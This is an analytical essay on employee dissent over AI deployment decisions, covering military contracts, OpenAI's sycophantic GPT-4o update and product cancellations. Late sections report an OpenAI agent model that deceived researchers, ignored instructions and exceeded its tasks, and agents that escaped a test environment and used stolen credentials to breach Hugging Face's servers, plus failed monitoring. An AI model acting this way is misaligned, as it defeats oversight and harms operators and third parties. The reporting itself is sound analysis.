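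Women, Black respondents and people in the Global South were more likely to say that colleagues valued their opinions. This is surprising because ethics staff in other studies have often said that colleagues from marginalised groups face greater risks when they speak up. But the sample consisted largely of white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, many of them South African, so the effects of race, sex and country are hard to separate. Olson and colleagues suggest that South African firms may be more open to staff objections because of ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility, and a tradition of corporate governance that gives employees more of a say. That might be right, but the survey can't establish it because it didn't compare workplaces directly.

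People who more often shared their views also reported having more influence. Speaking up may work better with practice, or people may speak up more where managers listen. If the second is true, encouraging engineers to speak up at a firm where managers don't listen won't achieve much.

An older British survey gives the highest success figures. The think tank Doteveryone commissioned a poll of 1,010 technology workers in early 2019, which Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, describe. Of these workers, 28% had seen a decision about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. The harms they named included addictive products, poor testing and job losses from automation. Among those who had seen such a decision:

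- 51% raised it with colleagues.
- 47% raised it with a manager or the personnel department.
- 29% reported it to an outside body.
- 18% left the company.
- 10% did nothing.

Of those who reported a concern, 79% said it was satisfactorily resolved. Among people working in AI the figure was 93%, yet 27% of the AI workers who had seen a harmful decision left their company as a result. At most 7% of these witnesses can have reported a concern that went unresolved, so at least 20% left without reporting anything or left although they regarded a concern as resolved. Perhaps some had several concerns and only one was resolved, or counted leaving as the solution.

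"Satisfactorily resolved" could also mean a manager explained the decision and the worker accepted it. That may be a good outcome, especially if the worker had misunderstood, but it doesn't mean the firm changed anything.

### Why there is no general success rate

It would be useful to know what proportion of refusals succeed. Nobody does, and averaging these surveys wouldn't help.

The studies measure different things. Miller and Coldicutt count satisfied workers, Olson and colleagues ask how often opinions influenced a product, and Miklian and Hoelscher report intentions. Widder and colleagues describe what people did and what they believe happened next. But they recruited partly through channels about software ethics, and people with a dramatic story may have been more willing to tell it. An engineer whose manager fixed the problem quickly might not think of it as an ethical concern.

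The mix of concerns matters just as much. Suppose firms act on 80% of objections to bugs and 10% of objections to whole products. In a sample of 80 bugs and 20 products, 66% of objections succeed. With 20 bugs and 80 products, only 24% do, even though firms treat each kind of objection the same way in both samples. The British survey included complaints about poor testing, which firms have their own reasons to fix, while many of the engineers in the 2022 study objected to military work or to a company's whole business. The different mix of concerns could account for a good part of the difference between the two studies' results.

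Most refusals leave no record. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms and found 91 abandoned AI systems. Organisations had abandoned 85% of those only after putting them into use, when outsiders could see them. Ideas that teams drop in private rarely reach such a database, and people who resign often don't find out what happened to the project. Some abandoned systems also come back, and several of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected their organisation to return to an abandoned project when it had more time or staff.

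*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that had engaged with industry practitioners. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why an objection failed, but more of them wouldn't show how often objections fail.

A firm could measure how often objections from its own staff lead to lasting changes. It would have to record each objection when someone raises it, along with its scope and what the person asked for, then check a year later whether it had made the change and kept it. The record would still miss people who object but say nothing, such as an engineer on a work visa who decides not to speak up.

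## When staff object to military and government customers

Staff objections to military and government customers are better documented than most. Staff publish letters, reporters obtain contract terms, and in one recent case two courts have ruled on how the government treated a company that refused. The product in these disputes is usually a general-purpose AI model or cloud storage rather than a finished agent. The deployment decision is whether to accept the customer and on what terms. The four questions about dissent apply here too, including whether the firm did what its staff asked and whether the change lasted.

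### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Managers defended the contract at first, and several employees resigned. In June the head of Google Cloud told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

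Days later Google published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The customer had not asked for these limits. They came close to what the petitioners had demanded but did not fully meet it. Google finished the work it had already agreed to do and said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

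Journalists and academics also criticised Maven, but staff protest is the most likely cause of Google's withdrawal. The best evidence comes from the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some officials there were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after employees protested. These officials had nothing to gain by exaggerating the influence of Google's engineers. Turner (2026), a research scientist who later tried to stop another military deal, quotes the article in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

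Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion. Turner attributes this to the new principles, though Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors after the protest ended Google's part in it. The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed and that Google still weighed benefits against harms. Turner replied that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that case-by-case weighing gives staff much less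 to hold managers to than a published list of things the company won't do.

### One scientist's campaign against the 2026 contract

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google. In a memo of 9 January 2026, it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Turner wanted Google to refuse as well.

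He didn't think a mass protest would work. He guessed that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it couldn't easily replace ten leading researchers, or perhaps even one. In terms of the replacement argument, he was looking for someone whose refusal would make a deal significantly less likely. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

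The campaign went as follows:

- Late February: About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division sign a petition asking Dean to fight for them.
- 9 March: Dean and other AI professionals sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.
- 17 March: Turner has lunch with Dean and proposes that he lead a new body to review contracts. Dean doesn't take up the idea.
- 1 April: Turner messages Hassabis about his 25-page proposal. Hassabis refers him to two senior policy staff, who never give Turner their assessment.
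- 27 April: More than 560 employees publish a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work.
- 28 April: The technology news site The Information reports that Google has signed.

Turner had tried to write a proposal that managers could accept. It ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. Google Cloud, which sells to the government, would have had two of the review body's seven seats. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed that he had done so.

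Turner describes his own campaign and is plainly angry with several people in it. But he gives dates, reproduces some of his messages and admits that he failed, which makes his account more reliable than most recollections. He doesn't reveal what Dean said at lunch. He only infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave, so the campaign didn't really test his theory that one irreplaceable person could stop a deal.

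### What Google agreed to

Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays The Information's account of the deal's terms. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Both parties agree that, unless people properly oversee and control it, the system "should not be used" in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

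*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts saw no enforceable obligation in the words "should not". Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Nolan that if a safeguard in the model stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company remained committed to the consensus against such uses without human oversight, and that giving the government access to its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

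Staff got none of the binding limits they had asked for, though they may have delayed the deal slightly. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the court brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google, because they feared the company might back out again. If that is right, the Maven protest was still affecting the Pentagon's view of Google eight years later. But Google signed within six weeks of the article.

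Google also stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner takes this as a sign that the company's reviews can sometimes stop a project. He adds that this is possible only when the reviewers know what the product is for, and they can't learn that from a contract that allows any lawful purpose.

### Why staff had less influence than in 2018

The letter to Pichai had about 1,000 signatures by early May. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and more than twice as many by 2026. The share of employees who signed therefore fell from about one in 20 in 2018 to fewer than one in 150 in 2026.

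Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told the Fortune reporter that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. She said Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. According to The Jerusalem Post, Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. Staff are less likely to notice an amendment than a new customer.

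The consequences of refusing had probably changed even more. In 2018 Google risked losing some military business. By April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and several of Google's competitors had already accepted the terms that its staff wanted it to reject. Even a protest as large as the one in 2018 might well have failed.

### Departures from DeepMind, and a union

Turner left after Google signed. Another DeepMind scientist, Andreas Kirsch, wrote publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

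Dean left in August. Fortune reported that the news broke minutes after staff learned that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean's case shows why a resignation is weak evidence of dissent unless the person gives a reason.

Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI and cloud services to Israel. The day after news of the Pentagon contract broke, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned in October.

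In a letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" in the face of military work. She had also stopped believing that the company's technology would benefit society overall, and called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea". Changing the Pentagon contract alone would probably not have resolved that objection. By Turner's reasoning, one research engineer's departure puts little pressure on Google. Neither his resignation nor hers is known to have changed the contract.

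The staff who resigned gave up jobs they had valued. Liguori, for example, had considered DeepMind a dream company. Google has also fired staff after open protests inside the company. It dismissed 28 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus, and more in the days that followed.

Some of those who stayed have tried to unionise. In May 2026, DeepMind's UK staff voted 98% in favour, The Next Web reported. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, says theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. The staff want Google to end military use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. A union can protect people who object and let them act together. But when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, so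 Google could recognise this one and still refuse to discuss its customers.

### Microsoft and an Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft cut a military customer off from some of its services in 2025, after more than a year of staff protest. A group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. Its members interrupted company events, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025 the company said it had so far found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

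On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, kept a vast archive of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Nine days later Microsoft said it would investigate with the help of an outside law firm. In late August protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired at least four more employees over protests at its headquarters.

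On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some services, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. He said the inquiry had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including its cybersecurity work, so the protesters got only a small part of what they had demanded.

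The timing suggests that the press report had more influence than the protests. Staff had objected for over a year without getting any service withdrawn, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments to customers. The dates support his explanation, although a company might prefer to credit a newspaper rather than employees it has just fired.

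In the inquiry, Microsoft confirmed parts of the story from its own accounts, documents and messages, without reading the customer's data. This raises the question of why the earlier review had found nothing. Microsoft could have examined the same kinds of records in May, though it may not have known what to look for until the Guardian told it.

Staff may also have contributed less visibly. The Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. If some of those sources were employees who disapproved of the work, internal dissent helped cause the withdrawal through a leak rather than a petition. The protests may also have made journalists more interested in the contract and Microsoft more anxious about the report. Nobody outside the company can say how much either mattered.

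Microsoft stopped supplying the services, but the surveillance probably continued. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the archive out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the objection came from management. Its chief executive points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on the US government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) But Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

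Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He said he could not "in good conscience accede" and that the Pentagon's latest wording made almost no progress on the two uses, Fortune reported. Several employees publicly praised him, according to Common Dreams. Since staff and management agreed, the case can't show whether staff could have changed a decision they disliked, but it does show how a refusal can harm a company.

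The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. The legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the company received two letters on 4 March, each based on a different law. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It says they have cost it billions of dollars in business.

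The two courts disagreed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and added that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that restrictions in a model could make a military operation fail.

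On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic had a good deal of leverage because the military already used its models for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, but not enough to change the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, while the Pentagon can buy from suppliers that accept any lawful use. But the Pentagon's continued pursuit of Anthropic suggests that the alternatives were not perfect substitutes.

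### Staff at other laboratories, and OpenAI's apology

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed the 9 March brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. They argued as experts that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. One court later ruled for Anthropic and the other against it, so it is hard to tell whether the brief helped. Its clearest known effect was on the Pentagon's opinion of Google.

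OpenAI's staff also objected to their own employer's deal, Beatrice Nolan reports. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and claimed that its deal protected them, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Nolan reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then apologised for the deal, which he said had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

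Altman's apology is useful evidence because it embarrassed him. But he admitted to haste and a bad impression, which doesn't show whether he was more worried about his engineers or his customers. The timing doesn't show this either, because both groups were protesting at once.

It is also hard to say how much the terms improved. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's did not, and seemed to lack Google's promise to adjust safety filters on request. But OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine these protections. The dissent may have changed the terms, but it did not end the contract, since OpenAI was among the eight companies on the Pentagon's list in May.

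### Who should decide what the military may do?

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". A serious democratic argument for this position is that voters choose the president and Congress, who are responsible for the armed forces and can lose office over how they use them, whereas nobody elected Amodei or the 1,000 people who signed Google's letter. If each supplier could forbid the uses it disliked, the country's defence policy would depend partly on the opinions of a few thousand well-paid engineers, many of whom live in the same region and some of whom aren't citizens.

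Google's managers make the related argument that democracies need AI companies to work with their governments if democratic values are to prevail over authoritarian ones. They can also point to real legal and business risks in refusing. Those risks explain why a company might give in to the government, but they don't show that the government should have the final say.

The Pentagon also has a practical worry. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work on the day. Google's departure from Maven gives the military some reason to worry about relying on companies whose staff may change their minds.

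Amodei agrees with more of this than the public quarrel suggests. In the Anthropic statement, he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He made two exceptions. The first is fully autonomous weapons, because he says today's AI isn't reliable enough for them. The people who build and test a model are well placed to judge that, just as an aircraft maker can judge whether a plane can safely carry a certain load. The second is mass surveillance of Americans. Objecting to that is a judgement about rights, in which engineers have no special expertise.

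The dissenters' best reply on surveillance is that "lawful" permits a lot. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it into detailed profiles, even though several laws appear to forbid mass surveillance of citizens. Legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could do this cheaply. The argument for leaving the decision to elected authorities is much stronger when they have considered the question. Turner adds that the executive partly judges for itself what is lawful, and cites its claim that it could legally kill more than 150 people in boats off Venezuela.

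Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument, because much of this work is classified and the public can't vote on what it doesn't know about. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office raised the question of whether the Pentagon would tell Congress and the public how it used the tools. Members of Congress are also elected, so engineers who ask for more disclosure to Congress are asking for more democratic control.

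Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. Companies routinely set conditions on what they sell, and a government that dislikes those conditions can choose another supplier. The argument seems right as long as real alternatives exist, as they did in 2026. It would be less convincing if only one company had a model capable of an essential task, because that company's conditions would then work much like a veto.

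The strength of the Pentagon's argument also depends on what the objector is trying to do. It is weak against Liguori, who refused to do the work herself. Her refusal takes no decision away from the government, since a democracy doesn't normally force civilians to build its weapons. Turner wanted his employer to decline a contract, or to sign it only with limits. That puts some pressure on the government but leaves it free to buy elsewhere, so the argument's strength against him depends on how easily the government can find another supplier. The argument is very strong against an engineer who secretly builds a block into software that soldiers already rely on, because that engineer would be taking the decision away from elected authorities and could get people killed.

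### The cases compared

| Case | What objectors demanded | Their leverage | What changed | What it cost them | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the project and never build technology for war | About 4,000 signatures and several resignations | Google didn't renew the contract and pledged not to build AI weapons | Some gave up their jobs | The pledge lasted until February 2025 |
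| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | End all contracts with the Israeli military and government | Disruptive protests, and possibly leaks to the press | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services to one unit | Microsoft fired several protesters | Began in September 2025, after the unit had reportedly moved its data |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Keep limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Management's support and a product the military already used | Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon signed with others | Blacklisting and, by Anthropic's account, billions of dollars in lost business | Limits still in place while the lawsuits continued in November 2026 |
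| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Stronger limits on military use | Staff dissent alongside a customer boycott | An apology and a promise to renegotiate parts of the deal | At least one senior employee resigned | OpenAI still had a Pentagon agreement in May 2026 |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse classified work, or accept it only with binding limits | About 1,000 signatures, an appeal to a senior scientist and resignations | No binding limits, and perhaps a short delay | Turner and Liguori gave up their jobs | Any delay ended in April 2026 |

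## When staff object to a product release

Staff also object to products that their company wants to release to the public. These objections often come from testers during testing, so outsiders seldom learn how the company weighed them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an exception, because the company later explained how it had overruled its testers.

### The update that flattered people

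The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to training. In one stage, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

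A small example with invented numbers shows how developers can end up with a flattering model without anyone wanting one. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

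Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process included no test for it.

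OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had tested well. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

This was mild for internal dissent. Some testers reported unease, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone asking for a delay. Its account is fairly credible because it is embarrassing to the company and doesn't present the testers' vague unease as a clear warning.

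The favourable figures were also weaker evidence than they looked. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating, so the model was likely to do well in the test. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of that training.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter explanation. The testers had been right, but OpenAI withdrew the update because of the feedback and monitoring after the launch.

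OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the company had used its tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress than to stop a release. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not say who would decide when a tester's unease was serious enough to stop a launch, and such a promise is hard to keep when the launch date is close and the figures are good.

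### Adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow adults to have sexually explicit conversations. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the feature indefinitely, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

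Objections came from several directions:

- Some employees doubted that explicit chats had much to do with OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity.
- OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, as The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
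- Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of product policy, spoke out against it.
- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

The feature was also hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used training data that included it, the models produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. To keep minors out, OpenAI planned to have AI estimate each user's age instead of checking identity documents. The Decoder reports that this system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time and that ChatGPT had 100 million users under 18 each week. If that error rate held for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

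The outcome was close to what the advisers wanted, and it came before any customer had used the feature. OpenAI's stated reason also fits their objection: it said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. But a company would rather cite research on users' wellbeing than admit that investors expected little profit from the idea. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and was already cutting back on consumer products. In the same week, it shut down its video generator, Sora, and said it would move resources to robotics and software agents.

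Internal objections seem to have contributed to the delay, but we can't know whether they would have been enough without the investors, the lawsuits and the faulty age check. The age check probably helped the objectors a good deal because it gave them a number to support their case, whereas GPT-4o's testers had only an impression to set against favorable figures.

OpenAI fired Beiermeister, who had objected to the feature, a few months before postponing it. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says this happened in early January and that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. TechSpot gives much the same account. Neither report settles who is right, and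 the order of events doesn't either.

### An agent model that OpenAI cancelled

Neither of these products was an automation agent. The closest documented case of internal objections stopping the release of one is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had expected to launch in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI scrapped the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

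*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. These are serious faults in an agent because its operator relies on it to stay within its permissions when nobody is watching. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the New York Times.

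The decision is at least consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update that deception could block a launch. But the reports don't distinguish the researchers' statements from the test results. If the model failed a required test, the researchers were doing their jobs and nobody had to defy a manager. The safety chief also seems to have agreed with them, so the case is better evidence that a release process can work than that dissent can work.

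OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Two months earlier, it had disclosed a serious incident involving its agents. Cancelling the release would probably hurt the company less than usual, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. A company that cancels one version can also release a repaired one later.

There seems to be no well-documented case in which objections from staff made managers delay or narrow an agent they wanted to ship.

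### Warnings about monitoring

A warning also failed in the case of OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of them had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, to get information they needed for a task.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) is about a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to Altman in October 2026. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. By their account, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The members of Congress added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when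 it answered an earlier letter in August.

The employees wanted only better monitoring of tests, which would have taken time but wouldn't have required cancelling a product. Their objection still failed because it threatened a launch date. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that many concerns failed for the same reason.

OpenAI has since produced some evidence that the two employees were at least partly right. In late October it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened, which would have given someone plenty of time to switch the agents off. But a replay is an easier test than live monitoring, because the company already knew what had gone wrong.

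By the time of the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The members of Congress wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place. The pause went well beyond what the two employees had asked for, but it came after the break-in, so little of it can be credited to their warning.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied the next day.

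OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the researchers after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

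The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

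Both sides could be sincere. Balesni's defence implies that he did share some material, so the dispute may be about which summaries are harmless and which are sensitive. A company that works with outside evaluators needs a rule about this, and staff need to know it before they share anything. The disappearing messages don't settle much, because many people use them out of habit, but they do make it harder to check what the researchers sent.

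OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about former employees, but its silence leaves outsiders unable to test its account. The researchers have at least said what they were working on and with whom. But they inferred OpenAI's motive, and no public internal record supports their inference.

The firings are not known to have changed any deployment decision. Their main effect may be on the people who still work at OpenAI. The researchers fear that what the company said about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That seems likely even if the firings were fully justified, because employees will probably talk to fewer outsiders if they hear that three colleagues lost their jobs after doing so but don't hear exactly what the three did wrong. In their letter to Altman, the members of Congress asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified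 dismissal, and the answers would help OpenAI's remaining staff too.

### What California's law protects

Beiermeister and the three researchers all had concerns about safety or policy, and in each case OpenAI gave another reason for the dismissal. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is punishing an objector or dismissing someone for misconduct. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, addresses part of this problem. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

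Under SB 53, these developers may not punish certain employees for reporting certain dangers, or use contracts and policies to stop them from doing so. Whether the Act protects a report depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it:

| | Protected by SB 53 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Most other employees, contractors, and staff of firms that build agents on another company's model |
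| What they report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Smaller harms, such as sycophancy, wrongly refused refunds or lost jobs |
| Whom they tell | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem | Journalists, the public, and nonprofits such as METR |

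Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular kinds of behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. Shifting the burden of proof matters because the company usually holds most of the records.

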